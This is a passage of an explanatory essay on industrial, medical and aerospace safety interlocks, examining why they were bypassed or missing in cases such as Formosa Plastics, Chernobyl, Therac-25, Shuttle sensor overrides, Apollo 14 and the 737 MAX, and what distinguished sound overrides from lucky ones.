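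The earlier runs presumably went well because somebody remembered the solvent. If so, they didn't show that the plant could run safely without the interlock, which was needed only on the day somebody forgot. It is easy to mistake such runs for evidence of safety, because each success makes the bypass look safer.

The board found many deficiencies besides the bypass. For example, nobody had reviewed and approved the unit's operating procedures before the start-up. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Status Change Summary* (2017) repeats one of the board's recommendations, that Bayer's hazard studies should specifically examine "intentional bypassing or other nullifications of safeguards". As the furnace calculation showed, analysts who assume in a hazard study that every interlock is switched on will badly underestimate the risk at a plant where people habitually switch one off.

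A habit of bypassing can also disable several protections together. AIChE's *Keep Critical Safeguards Functional* (2019) describes a 1999 explosion at a plant that processed alumina slurry, which tended to solidify if it stopped moving. To keep it moving, operators controlled the pressure by hand and bypassed the high-pressure interlock to exceed the design limit. The site had also disabled relief valves that leaked after they had opened. Then an electrical failure cut the power, but the steam pressure stayed on, and the pressure rose until a vessel burst. The explosion and hot caustic liquid injured 29 people.

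The plant had several layers of protection, but the pressure control and the interlock had been defeated to keep the slurry moving, and the valves had been disabled for a similar reason, to avoid stopping production. This is a common-cause failure, but an engineer would not find it by looking for shared wiring or dirt. The operators did have a real problem. AIChE notes that designers typically expect a real process condition to trigger a safety system less than once a year, and that more frequent trips may point to a fault in the design of the process. If the slurry could move only at unsafe pressures, the plant needed a different way of moving it.

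### Bypasses based on a mistake about the plant

An operator may also bypass an interlock because he is wrong about what it is protecting. On 23 April 2004, an operator at the Formosa Plastics plant in Illiopolis, Illinois, was cleaning a reactor that was out of service. The plant made PVC from vinyl chloride, which is flammable. Cleaning the reactor involved opening its bottom valve, but he went to the wrong reactor, which was running and under pressure. An interlock kept that reactor's bottom valve shut.

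According to H2Tools, a website on hydrogen safety, he forced the valve open by attaching an air hose labeled "Emergency Air". The hot contents poured onto the floor and caught fire, killing the operator, his supervisor and three others. The explosion destroyed most of the reactor building, and the authorities evacuated local people for two days.

Nobody could ask the operator why he did it. But if he believed he was at the empty reactor, a valve that would not open would have looked like a faulty interlock. More confidence in interlocks might have helped, but independent evidence about this reactor would have been more useful, such as a pressure reading beside the valve that could have shown him his mistake.

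Formosa had received warnings before the explosion. EHS Today's *CSB*, a news report on the investigation, says that in 2003 an operator at the company's plant in Baton Rouge, Louisiana, had also opened the bottom valve of the wrong reactor, releasing 8,000 pounds of vinyl chloride. The company made improvements there but not at Illiopolis, because the valve controls were different. In February 2004, an Illiopolis operator bypassed a bottom-valve interlock and also released vinyl chloride. Formosa then decided that the interlock needed extra controls, but the fatal explosion came two months later. Plastemart's *Formosa report blames owners for plant failure and explosion* says that the previous owner, Borden Chemical, recognised in 1992 that the bypass needed changes but did not make them.

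The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, in *CSB Issues Final Report and Safety Video on Formosa Plastics Explosion* (2007), concluded that the accident happened when the operator overrode the interlock, but it also criticised both owners for not planning adequately for human error. The second point matters more, because blaming the operator would have left the hose used for the override in place for the next person who went to the wrong reactor.

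Four months later, an authorised bypass caused an explosion at the Sterigenics plant in Ontario, California. The plant sterilised medical products with ethylene oxide, a flammable gas, and destroyed the waste gas in a device with an open flame. Interlocks were supposed to keep a flammable mixture from reaching the flame. On 19 August 2004, maintenance staff troubleshooting a sterilisation chamber bypassed the interlocks while emptying it. The gas reached the flame and exploded, injuring four workers.

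EHS Today quotes the lead investigator as saying that Sterigenics had not made sure a maintenance supervisor authorized to override the safety programs understood the dangers. The company had also not thoroughly studied explosion hazards. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *CSB Issues Final Report in 2004 Explosion at Sterigenics International Facility* (2006) also lists the ordinary window glass in the control room among the causes of the explosion and injuries. The damage disrupted the plant for nine months.

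Many rules on authorised bypasses rely on approval by a designated person. The Sterigenics accident shows that this is not enough, because a supervisor who doesn't know what an interlock is for cannot judge whether it is safe to bypass.

### Chernobyl: which disabled protections mattered

In August 1986, Soviet experts told a meeting in Vienna that operators had caused the Chernobyl accident that April by breaking rules and disabling protections. INSAG, an international advisory group on nuclear safety, found the explanation plausible and largely repeated it. The group changed its mind about much of this in the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), usually called INSAG-7.

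The Chernobyl accident happened on 26 April 1986, during a test of a turbine generator with the reactor at low power. Operators could disable some safety systems and bypass automatic shutdowns by connecting jumper wires to accessible terminals, and the procedures sometimes allowed this. The first report on the accident listed three protections that had been disabled.

INSAG had called the disconnection of Chernobyl's emergency core cooling system a violation, but the step was in the approved test procedure, and the chief engineer had the authority to approve it and had done so. INSAG later believed that the disconnection had no effect on the accident. It still objected that the reactor had run at half power for about 11 hours without emergency cooling, which nobody had planned.

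Operators also disabled a trip that would have shut down the reactor when both turbines stopped. They did this so they could repeat the test, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. INSAG's first report claimed that this trip "would have saved the reactor". The revised report says that normal procedures required operators to disable it at such low power, and that the trip might have destroyed the reactor slightly sooner. Nuclear Engineering International estimates that disabling it delayed the accident by 39 seconds.

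The remaining protection was a trip for low water in the steam drums, where steam separates from the water. Nuclear Engineering International says that operators disabled one of the drum-level trips because they were struggling to control the level, and that another gave adequate protection at that power. INSAG-7 is inconsistent, saying in one place that the operators technically broke a rule by not resetting the trip level and in another that they did not disable the trip. It concludes that the accident would have happened either way.

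At Chernobyl, a flaw in the shutdown system meant that a trip, or emergency shutdown, could destroy the reactor. Operators control a reactor's power with rods that absorb neutrons, which drop into the core during a trip. Each rod at Chernobyl had a length of graphite attached below the absorbing part. When a fully withdrawn rod started to move down, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core, which briefly increased the reaction there. The rods also took 18 seconds to go all the way in. In addition, more steam in the cooling water could increase the reactor's power, which made still more steam.

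By the time of the test, the operators had withdrawn almost all the control rods. INSAG isn't certain what started the final power surge, but it thinks the rods' entry into the core probably contributed decisively. The shutdown system was not fail-safe, because using it could make the reactor more dangerous.

The protection that would have mattered most, an automatic trip to enforce the minimum number of rods, did not exist. Operators were supposed to keep the equivalent of at least 15 rods in the core, but during the test they went below this limit, probably without knowing it. The computer that calculated the figure was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes for each calculation. The operators thought the limit was there to help them spread the power evenly, and did not know that going below it made the reactor unstable. Engineers had discovered the flaw in the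 rods at another plant in 1983, and the chief designer had said he would fix it, but he never did.

INSAG still criticized the operators, who started the test at 200 megawatts instead of the planned 700 and changed the procedure on the spot. It also thought that the disabling of protections was treated "rather lightly", both in the procedures and by the staff. Plants with the same type of reactor later introduced a two-key system to prevent staff from bypassing the emergency protection while the reactor was at power. This was sensible, but by INSAG's account it would probably not have prevented the accident. The plants also introduced a faster shutdown system, which addressed a much more important problem.

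### Therac-25: the interlocks that the designers left out

The Therac-25 radiotherapy machine lacked its most important interlocks because the manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), never fitted them, not because anyone bypassed them. The machine gave massive overdoses to six patients between June 1985 and January 1987. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits, regulators' files and letters.

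The machine treated shallow tumours with a beam of electrons, which magnets spread out to a safe strength. For deeper tumours, it aimed a beam with about 100 times the current at a metal target to produce X-rays. A cone-shaped filter then evened out the X-rays and absorbed most of them. A turntable moved the equipment for each treatment into the beam's path. The main hazard was that the machine might fire the high-current beam with the turntable in the wrong position.

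Manufacturers traditionally used electromechanical interlocks to check the turntable's position. AECL's previous model, the Therac-20, had mechanical interlocks and independent circuits that monitored the beam. Its designers had added a computer to a machine that could already work without one, and kept the existing protection. AECL designed the Therac-25 around its computer and replaced many of the hardware interlocks with software checks. Leveson and Turner note that companies were increasingly deciding that hardware interlocks weren't worth the expense, or putting more faith in software.

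AECL's 1983 safety analysis explicitly left out programming errors. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 0.00000000001 and gave no justification. The reliability formulas have the same weakness if the engineer enters only the failures that are easy to count.

#### The "P" key

The Therac-25 stopped often, and most of the stops had nothing to do with patient safety. A radiation therapist at one clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. The screen often showed only the word "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64, which the operator's manual did not explain. After a fault that the software classed as minor, the machine paused, and the operator could resume treatment by pressing "P", for "proceed", up to five times before she had to reset the machine.

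One operator involved in an overdose testified that she had become insensitive to malfunctions. She had also learned in training that the machine had "so many safety mechanisms" that an overdose was virtually impossible. It is hard to blame her for pressing the key, because she had seen hundreds of harmless pauses and the manufacturer had given her a very quick way to end them.

In July 1985, a radiation therapy machine in Hamilton, Ontario, shut down five seconds into a treatment and displayed "no dose". The operator pressed "P" four times, and each time the machine shut down again with the same message. An AECL technician later estimated that the patient had received between 13,000 and 17,000 rads. A normal single treatment is about 200.

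AECL blamed a switch that sensed the turntable's position, although its engineers could not reproduce the fault. They modified the switch system and claimed the machine was now at least 100,000 times safer. The Canadian regulator wanted dose-rate malfunctions to force a full reset, which would have removed the option to press "P". AECL instead reduced the retries from five to three. A consultant to the clinic had recommended an independent device to check the turntable, as did the regulator and the clinic's lawyer, but AECL did not install one at the time.

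The claim about the switch also misled hospital staff. When a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed strange burns that December, the hospital considered an overdose and rejected it. According to Leveson and Turner, its physicist later explained that with such a large improvement in safety, the staff had not believed the machine could be at fault.

#### The software error at Tyler

The cause of two fatal overdoses became clear in Tyler, Texas, in 1986. On 21 March, an experienced operator typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron, and quickly corrected the mistake. The screen showed that the beam was ready. When she started the treatment, the machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54". The dose display showed 6 units out of the 202 she had requested, so she pressed "P" to deliver the rest.

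The patient had already felt something like an electric shock and was getting up from the table when the second dose hit him. The operator could not see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken. Later simulations suggested a dose of 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second, over an area about a centimetre across. He died five months later. On 11 April, the same operator made the same correction for another patient, who died within three weeks.

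The dose display read low because the beam was so strong that it saturated the sensors measuring it. An operator who wondered whether the alarm was real would naturally check the dose, but the fault that caused the overdose had also made that reading wrong. Operators can use a second reading to check an alarm only if the hazard cannot corrupt that reading.

The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator to reproduce the message and found that it appeared only when she edited the prescription quickly. AECL's engineer could not produce the error until Hager told him to type faster. The program could treat data entry as complete before the operator changed "x" to "e". One routine would then keep the beam settings for X-rays, while another moved the turntable to the position for electrons. The software apparently did not check for this mismatch.

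An interlock cut off the beam after about 0.3 seconds, which was too late. Speed is easy to overlook in a safety layer, but an interlock that always detects the hazard is still useless if the harm happens before it can act.

#### Why the Therac-20 only blew fuses

After the Tyler accidents, Frank Borger, a physicist at a radiation therapy centre in Chicago, wondered whether the Therac-20 his centre used to teach students had the same fault. Its fuses had been blowing and its circuit breakers tripping ever since the centre acquired it, perhaps three times a week when a new class started and then not at all for months. Borger found that new students edited the settings in unusual ways, and that some of these edits set off the same software error. The Therac-20's protective circuits kept the beam from turning on, so the error damaged only fuses.

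Two machines had the same software error, but only the one without independent hardware to stop the beam killed people. This comparison is about as close as accident investigations get to an experiment. The machines differed in other ways, and nobody knows how often the error occurred on each, but the mechanism is clear enough that this doesn't weaken the case much. On the other machine, a simple interlock protected patients from a software fault that the interlock's designers had not known about.

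The protection was working each time a fuse blew, but the blown fuses also looked exactly like nuisance trips. Someone counting them would have seen a machine that shut down several times a week, never with a patient in danger, and might have concluded that the protection was too sensitive. Anyone who wants to remove an interlock because it seems to trip needlessly should first find out what causes the trips, as Borger did.

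An effective interlock can also hide faults in the system behind it. Nobody noticed the Therac-20's software fault for years because the hardware interlocks kept it from hurting anyone. Leveson writes in *Medical Devices* that the Therac-25's software worked tens of thousands of times before it overdosed a patient. AECL took this reliability as proof of safety. If a safety layer often has to correct a controller, engineers should count those corrections as failures of the controller, even when no harm follows.

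Leveson and Turner blame the accidents on poor software engineering, careless investigation of the early reports and a design that relied on software for safety, as well as on the software errors themselves. Fixing each error as it appeared did not prevent further overdoses. Another patient at Yakima received one in January 1987, after the Tyler error was known. AECL finally added hardware safeguards as part of a recall.

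Some engineers have kept making the same choice. Leveson wrote 30 years later, in *The Therac-25*, that software often controls the hardware backups that machines still have, so a backup may share the fault it is supposed to protect against. Uber made a comparable decision when it disabled the factory-fitted emergency braking in its self-driving test car during automated driving. The car later killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

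### The bypasses that nobody investigates

Each of these investigations followed a serious accident. Suppose operators bypass a low-flow interlock during 1,000 start-ups, and the flow fails in two of them. Investigators write two reports, both correctly finding that the interlock would have prevented a fire. No one writes a report on the other 998 start-ups. A reader of the two reports learns that bypasses can cause fires, but not that this happened once in 500 start-ups. To judge whether the bypass was worthwhile, the reader would also need to know how much harm the interlock would have caused by interrupting those start-ups.

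The accident reports contain hints of this missing group. Bayer's operators had bypassed their interlock in earlier runs, and Rotterdam's used their switches routinely. Surveys are a better way to find out how often people defeat interlocks, though they have their own problems.

Some of the missing cases count against bypassing. Interlocks that work don't produce accident reports either, and the successes of the Therac-20's interlocks would have gone unnoticed if Borger had not become curious about some fuses. Many serious accidents are missing too. Leveson and Turner cite a US government study which found that the medical device regulator knew of fewer than 1% of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions in hospitals.

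The harm from unnecessary trips is even easier to miss, because it rarely leads to an investigation unless something else goes wrong. The Rotterdam fire is a partial exception, because the crew were restarting furnaces that a chain of trips had shut down. Marsh traces the chain to a voltage dip that stopped a fan on a shared boiler, and lists poor procedures for restarting all six furnaces together as one of the root causes. The fire shows the danger of bypassing an interlock, but it also shows how a shutdown can lead people to make dangerous decisions.

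Knowing the outcome also makes the warnings look clearer than they were. During the alarm flood at Rotterdam, more than 60 top-priority alarms came in every ten minutes, but a reader already knows that the low-flow alarm was the one that mattered. After the first Therac-25 overdose, in Georgia in June 1985, the hospital's physicist called AECL to ask whether the machine could fire an electron beam without spreading it. Three days later, AECL's engineers told him this was impossible. An AECL manager later described his questions as "rather odd". Leveson thinks the call should have started an extensive investigation, and she is probably right, given how badly the machine could hurt people. But this is much easier to see now that we know five more overdoses followed.

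Investigators' sources can also mislead them. Leveson and Turner could not get detailed information about how AECL developed its software, and they admit that it is hard to describe events without unintentionally filtering them. The prosecutors' account of Rotterdam addresses whether Esso had broken the terms of its permit, so it concentrates on broken procedures and doesn't discuss the flood of alarms.

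Investigators who find a disabled interlock after an accident may stop looking too soon, because it is an obvious explanation. Chernobyl is the best evidence that this is a serious problem, because the same advisory group judged the accident twice. In 1986, it concluded that a trip the operators had disabled would have prevented the explosion. It didn't yet know about the flaw in the control rods.

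## Spaceflight and aviation cases: when the sensor was wrong

Spaceflight provides unusually good evidence on overrides that ended well, because controllers record each flight second by second and engineers study the anomalies afterwards. In July 1985, faulty sensors triggered the automatic shutdown of a healthy engine on the Space Shuttle Challenger as it climbed to orbit. A flight controller then had the crew disable automatic shutdown on the two remaining engines.

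### STS-51-F: the engine temperature limits

Each of the Shuttle's three main engines had a high-pressure pump for its hydrogen fuel. An engine could explode if its pump ran too hot, so a computer shut the engine down if the pump's temperature passed a limit called the redline. Two sensors measured the temperature, each a very thin platinum wire whose electrical resistance rose with heat. The computer ignored readings so extreme that only a broken sensor could produce them.

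NASA's *STS 51-F National Space Transportation System Mission Report* (1985) gives the timings. One of the centre engine's sensors began to fail two minutes after lift-off, and its reading drifted. The other failed less than two minutes later, and the computer discarded it. At 5 minutes 43 seconds the drifting reading crossed the redline. It was still low enough to be plausible, so the computer shut down the engine. The other sensor might have shown that the reading was wrong if it had still been working.

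The crew aimed for a lower orbit and dumped about two tonnes of fuel to save weight. NASA's *Sensors cited as cause of center engine shutdown on 51-F* (1985), a newsletter story, describes the decisions in mission control. When the first engine stopped, the Shuttle automatically switched off the temperature limits on the other two, in case more sensors failed. At seven minutes, the Shuttle was going fast enough to reach a runway in Europe on one engine. Jenny Howard, the controller responsible for the engines, then had the crew switch the limits back on. "We don't want to inhibit (the sensors) unless we really have to," she explained.

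About a minute later, Challenger passed the point where it could lose another engine and still drop its external fuel tank safely. Within seconds, a sensor on a second engine crossed the redline. Three of the six sensors had failed. The newsletter reports that the last one on that engine was reading close to the limit, while the mission report says only that it stayed within limits. Howard called "limits to inhibit", the flight director repeated it, and the crew switched off the protection. Both engines ran for another minute and a half, until the normal cutoff, and Challenger reached orbit.

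Howard could check the temperature readings against instruments that did not depend on the platinum wires. A pump running hot would have needed more power, so an oxidiser valve should have moved to supply it. After the flight, engineers confirmed that the centre engine's valve had not moved and that its discharge pressures had been normal. Controllers received the same kinds of data during the climb, and Howard said the other engines' readings looked good.

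The wires were also a known weakness. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Longstanding Problem Caused Engine Shutdown Last Month*, sensors in test firings in 1983 had reported about 3,000 degrees Fahrenheit, when the safe maximum was 1,300. Three more had failed during earlier launches. The engine's manufacturer found that the platinum became brittle at 1,970 degrees, the temperature at which workers joined the sensor's metal parts. It lowered that temperature to 1,800 degrees, but testing took so long that the new sensors first flew on the mission after Challenger's. (The newspaper counts four sensors per engine, perhaps because it includes another pump.)

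The override was still risky. If the pump had really been overheating, Howard would have had to notice and get a message to the crew before the engine exploded, whereas the automatic system needed only three consecutive bad readings, taken a second apart. The newsletter describes the decision as a bet that a trained person could react as fast as a computer. That seems optimistic, and the better argument for the override is that the pump was probably healthy.

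Nobody knows whether the call made a difference. Tom Holloway, who ran the flight directors' office, said it might be wrong to claim that Howard had saved the Shuttle, because it was hard to tell whether the last sensor would have stopped the engine. But he thought the call could have saved it. Brian Perry, who chose between the abort options, said there was always an acceptable place to land, and that the difficulty was where the tank would come down. The stakes may therefore have been lower than the story suggests. Howard's decision was still sound, because she had to make it before anyone could know what the last sensor would do.

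### Apollo 14: the abort button

In February 1971, about three hours before Apollo 14's lunar module was due to start its descent to the Moon, ground controllers noticed a signal from its abort button, which nobody had pressed. The astronauts, Alan Shepard and Edgar Mitchell, tapped the panel and the signal disappeared, but it soon came back. Astronomy magazine reports four false signals and says NASA suspected a loose ball of solder inside the switch.

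The signal did nothing in orbit, but during the descent it would have sent the module straight back up. Don Eyles, the MIT programmer who had written the code that monitored the button, recalls in *In Their Own Words* that the crew would have been safe but the mission ruined. He had to find a way to bypass that code.

*Masking the Abort Discrete* (Fjeld, 2009) explains the workaround. Four times a second, a routine checked a flag that allowed aborts. If both the flag and an abort button were on, the computer started an abort program. Turning the flag off, the obvious remedy, was not enough because the software turned it on again 0.2 seconds after the engine started. The module would then have been exposed to an unwanted abort while Mitchell typed the command to clear the flag.

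Eyles closed this gap by using another check in the same routine. Before starting an abort, the routine checked the number of the running program to avoid starting an abort twice. If Mitchell stored an abort program's number in that memory location before ignition, the routine would ignore the button.

With the false number in place, the computer would not open the throttle fully after 26 seconds or let the guidance program steer, so Shepard pushed the throttle up by hand and Mitchell turned on the guidance. Mitchell then turned off the abort flag and restored the correct program number. Without that last step, the computer would have given the landing radar too much weight at high altitude, making the descent rough. The whole procedure took 61 keystrokes.

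Apollo Explorer's *Apollo Expeditions to the Moon* says the ground team developed and verified the procedure within two hours. Eyles says it took a couple of simulated landings to work out the problems. The landing radar malfunctioned later in the descent, but Fjeld says the workaround was not to blame, because the radar had switched to the wrong scale 38 seconds before Mitchell entered any of the commands.

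Unlike Howard, Eyles was overriding a trip that would have been safe. He was protecting the landing, so the override made sense only if it added very little danger for the crew. It removed the quickest way to abort, but the crew could still abort more slowly. Mitchell could turn the flag back on with about 17 keystrokes, after which the buttons would work again, and the module had a separate guidance system that could also take it back to orbit.

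The evidence that the signal was false was also exceptionally strong. The button was meant to transmit the astronauts' own decision, and they knew they had not pressed it. An operator looking at a low-flow alarm can't be nearly as sure that the alarm is false.

### The Shuttle's hydrogen cutoff sensors

The Shuttle's engines normally stopped when the Shuttle reached the right speed, with some fuel left over. If a leak or a faulty engine used up the hydrogen early, the engines would get only oxygen and could explode. Four engine cutoff sensors near the bottom of the hydrogen tank guarded against this. The computers began checking them about ten seconds before the planned cutoff, and two "dry" readings out of four would stop the engines. According to the NASA case study *STS-114* (Ransom, 2012), the hydrogen sensors had never stopped the engines in flight.

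Martinez and Welzyn explain how the system handled a broken wire in *Lessons Learned from the Space Shuttle Engine Cutoff System (ECO) Anomalies*. Each sensor was a platinum wire whose resistance was low in liquid hydrogen and higher when dry. An electronics box measured the resistance and sent a signal if the sensor was dry. If the circuit broke, the box sent no signal, and the computers treated this as "wet".

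This is an energise-to-trip design, in which a broken wire gives the same reading as a full tank. If three of the four circuits broke, the remaining sensor could not stop the engines even with the tank empty. Engineers checked for broken circuits before launch by sending a test command that made the box output "dry" only if the circuit was intact. After the Challenger accident in 1986, NASA required all four hydrogen sensors to pass this test.

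#### Replacing parts without finding the cause

Two circuits failed during a fuelling test in April 2005, one with the tank full and the other after engineers had drained it. The engineers replaced the electronics box and a wiring harness, and a second test with the same tank went perfectly. In July, with another new box and a different tank, a third circuit failed and stopped the countdown of STS-114, the first Shuttle flight since the Columbia accident of 2003.

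When engineers took the original box apart, they found a tear in one circuit and a broken solder joint in another, the same two circuits that had failed in April. But both circuits still conducted electricity, and the defects turned out to be a coincidence.

Investigators then suspected the sensors, some of which had poorly made joints. Wilson, Kichak and colleagues (2009), in *STS-114 Engine Cut-off Sensor Anomaly Technical Consultation Report*, recommended testing this theory at very low temperatures. NASA's safety engineers repeatedly cycled 50 sensors in liquid hydrogen in December 2005, and none failed. NASA still fitted better-made sensors to later tanks. A fuel-level sensor that NASA had not replaced failed in July 2006, and people took this as support for the theory. That September, the circuit of a newer cutoff sensor also failed.

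All four circuits and the fuel-level sensor's circuit passed through a single connector in the tank wall. Engineers had examined several of these connectors without finding the fault. In one test they left off the outer plug, where the fault turned out to be. In another case they took the plug apart before analysing it, to keep the wiring intact so that the tank could fly.

The fault was also hard to reproduce. *Shuttle Liquid Hydrogen (LH2) Engine Cut-Off (ECO) System Anomaly* (Stirling, 2008) describes experiments in which engineers moved a connector pin in and out of its socket in liquid nitrogen. Clean pins and pins coated only with grease never lost contact. Pins with frost lost contact once, briefly. Pins with both grease and water lost contact most of the time. The fault required cold, movement and contamination together, so testing a warm or clean connector would not reveal it.

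#### From four working sensors to three

For the next launch attempt in July 2005, managers agreed to accept three working sensors under certain conditions. Engineers swapped the wiring of sensors 2 and 4. If channel 2 failed again, they would attribute the fault to the electronics box, and if the failure moved to channel 4, they would attribute it to the sensor. Either way, they would treat the fault as affecting one circuit, and the Shuttle could launch. No circuit failed, and the Shuttle launched on 26 July.

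In her epilogue to the case study, Ransom gives one argument for this rule. NASA had consulted the retired engineer who designed the electronics box. He said he had included a fourth sensor as a spare for use on the ground, because nobody could repair a broken one during a launch attempt. The flight needed only three. This argument is reasonable if sensors fail one at a time for separate reasons.

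Suppose that each circuit independently has a 1% chance of failing "wet" during the climb. With four working at lift-off, the chance that at least three fail is about 4 in a million. With three working, two failures are enough to remove the protection, and the chance of that is about 3 in 10,000. That may be acceptable for a system that had never been needed. But if there is one chance in ten that whatever broke the first circuit will break two more, the protection would be missing in at least one flight in ten, over 300 times as often as the independent calculation suggests. As with the beta factor, the shared cause accounts for most of the risk. A failed sensor is also evidence of a shared cause, so managers who count only the lost vote will underestimate the risk.

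NASA gradually relaxed its requirement for four working sensors. By July 2006, it would accept three, but only on a second launch attempt. In September it made a one-off exception after the new sensor's circuit failed, although all four sensors worked on launch day. On 16 November it adopted the three-sensor rule unconditionally, still without knowing the cause.

Launching with a broken circuit also risked stopping the engines too early. In late 2007, laboratory tests showed that a broken circuit could send a false "dry" signal for 2 to 10 milliseconds when it reconnected. The flight computers checked the sensors every 40 milliseconds and stored even a single "dry" reading, so each false signal had roughly a 5% to 25% chance of counting as a vote to stop the engines. Two such votes could trigger a stop, which could destroy the Shuttle if it came in roughly the first four seconds of the ten-second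 window. Managers kept the three-sensor rule, partly because the sensors had not failed since September 2006.

On 6 December 2007, two sensor circuits failed almost simultaneously as NASA prepared to launch STS-122, and a third failed after workers drained the tank. In another fuelling test on 18 December, engineers traced the fault to the connector using equipment that sends a pulse along a wire and times the echo from a break. Oil, moisture or air had probably frozen into an insulating layer on the pins, which moved slightly as they cooled. NASA had the pins soldered to their sockets, and the sensors worked from then on.

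Martinez and Welzyn concede that the relaxed rule and the swapped wiring in July 2005 "would have (and may have) allowed launch with a faulty feedthrough connector". The successful flight did not show that the decision was right, because the hydrogen sensors were not needed on that flight and the tank burned up on re-entry before anyone could inspect the connector.

NASA's failure analysis had already listed the connector as a single point of failure, a part that could disable all the sensors by itself. Many people had dismissed a 2005 estimate of the risk of such a common-cause failure as too pessimistic. The original designers had apparently accepted a single connector because they thought extra holes in the tank would make hydrogen leaks more likely.

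The connector had also become less reliable over time. Its supplier had switched to a socket with less contact area and changed the silicone around the pins. After the Columbia accident grounded the fleet, the connectors stayed plugged together for an average of about 50 months before use, instead of 14, and nobody had tested them after years in that state.

### Boeing 737 MAX: one sensor and an automatic protection

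Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, after an automatic protection acted on a false reading and the crews couldn't override it in time. The crashes killed 346 people. Boeing had given the aircraft larger engines, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled when the nose was high. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

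MCAS responded to the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The aircraft had a sensor for this on each side of its nose, but MCAS used only one on any flight. If that sensor read too high, MCAS would push the nose down even when the actual angle was safe. The pilot could stop it with the trim switches on the control column, but it could start again five seconds later. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the column also stopped automatic nose-down trim, but Boeing designed MCAS so that this didn't stop it. Boeing also left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

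On the Lion Air aircraft that crashed in 2018, one sensor read about 21 degrees too high. A different crew had flown it with the same fault the evening before. They cut the electrical power to the stabiliser with two switches and reached their destination. This was a good override, but the crew did not mention it in the maintenance log, and neither the mechanics nor the next crew learned of it.

The Ethiopian Airlines crew used the switches in 2019 but still crashed. The aircraft was flying so fast that they could not turn the manual trim wheel against the force of the air. They apparently restored the power to get electric trim back, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. An override that works only at moderate speeds, or only in the first few seconds, offers much less protection than its designers may assume. American accident investigators found that Boeing's simulator tests of unintended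 MCAS activation left out the other alarms a bad sensor would set off.

US regulators approved a redesign in November 2020. MCAS now compares the readings from both sensors and switches off for the rest of the flight if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more. It can act only once each time the nose gets too high, and it can't move the stabiliser further than the pilots can counter by pulling on the column.

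Boeing replaced MCAS's single sensor with something close to a 2-out-of-2 voting pair. The pair misses more real hazards than a single sensor, but it suits MCAS because a 737 MAX can fly safely without the system and may crash if it repeatedly activates by mistake. A common-cause failure could still make both sensors read too high, so the limits on how far and how often MCAS can act may matter more than the second sensor.

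European regulators also let pilots pull a circuit breaker to silence a false stall warning, which shakes the control column and can distract the crew.

### What separated sound overrides from lucky ones

Independent evidence is the most useful thing an operator can have before overriding a sensor. The instruments that supported Howard's judgement measured different things in different ways. The Shuttle managers in 2005 had four sensors, but all the signals came through one connector, so three good readings before launch were weaker evidence than they seemed. NASA later added voltage measurements that could distinguish a wet sensor from a broken circuit. The 737 MAX had a second angle-of-attack sensor on the other side of the nose, but the software did not use its readings.

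It also matters whether anyone knows how the sensor fails. The engine temperature sensors failed when their wires broke, and engineers had seen the breaks under a microscope. For the cutoff sensors, they had only a list of possible causes. Managers acted as though replacing each suspect part would solve the problem, then took the next successful launch as confirmation. But an intermittent fault often disappears after an unrelated repair. Martinez and Welzyn conclude that nobody should rely on the expected behaviour of an unexplained fault unless the consequences of being wrong are acceptable. This is a good rule, but following it would have kept the Shuttle grounded for a long time.

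The harm a trip can do also depends on when the decision comes. Howard could not stop and investigate, but a launch team could, because the safe state for a Shuttle on the pad was to stay there. Waiting carried some risk, since each fuelling was hazardous and put stress on the tank, but it was far less dangerous than flying without a protection that might be needed. The three-sensor rule is therefore harder to defend than Howard's decision, even though both involved faulty Shuttle sensors.

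A sound override also has a time limit. Howard switched the limits back on once the Shuttle could tolerate losing an engine, and her second override lasted about 90 seconds. Eyles's workaround covered a single descent. But the three-sensor rule began as an exception for one launch and became permanent within 16 months. Airlines are also tempted to let temporary exceptions become permanent, which is one reason they work from approved lists of equipment that is allowed to be broken at take-off, often with repair deadlines.

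Finally, somebody has to have clear authority to decide. The Houston team had practised engine failures so often that three words told everyone what to do. There is more time for argument while the Shuttle is still on the ground, and NASA needed it after the failures of 6 December 2007. Bergin's *STS-122* published internal emails from that week. Wayne Hale, the Shuttle's manager, thought the hydrogen cutoff system had perhaps never been reliable, and that it was time to consider flying without it. He wanted a review first, and suggested a risk of around 1 in 300 might be acceptable because the programme already accepted others of that size. He also thought the person in charge would have to decide without unanimous agreement.

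Most of William McArthur's colleagues had heard an instruction to "find rationale for flight". McArthur, a safety manager and former astronaut, objected that they should be asking whether the risk was acceptable. He was right, because people who set out to find a reason for a bypass usually find one. That week, engineers were also presenting analyses in which they wrongly concluded that the connector could not be at fault.

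Hale was right that somebody had to decide, but clear authority helps only if the person who has it is willing to hear objections. The astronauts' office insisted on going back to requiring all four sensors, and the managers agreed to do so for the next attempt, on 9 December. One sensor failed within minutes of the start of fast fuelling, and the Shuttle did not launch.

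## Surveys and experiments: how often safety devices are disabled, and why

Accident investigators rarely see the bypasses that end without harm. The most thorough attempts to measure how common these are come from Germany, where the bodies that insure employers against work accidents also inspect factories. In 2006 their federation, the HVBG, published a study of safeguards on metalworking machines. Its successor, the DGUV, ran a simpler survey across all industries from 2020 to 2022. Safeguards here include interlocked doors, plain fences, and light barriers, which stop a machine when somebody reaches through a beam.

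### Estimates from German factories

Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues (2006), in *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen*, explain that they did not count defeated safeguards directly because accident records had no code for them and visiting all of the roughly 133,000 metalworking firms would have taken inspectors years. Operators who heard that an inspector was coming could also hide most defeats in time, since about 90% of those the team later examined were quick to undo.

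A short questionnaire in 2004, handed out mostly at the insurers' training centres, drew 940 responses. On average, respondents estimated that nearly 37% of safeguards were defeated. *Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines* (Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, 2006) splits this into 14% defeated permanently and 23% temporarily.

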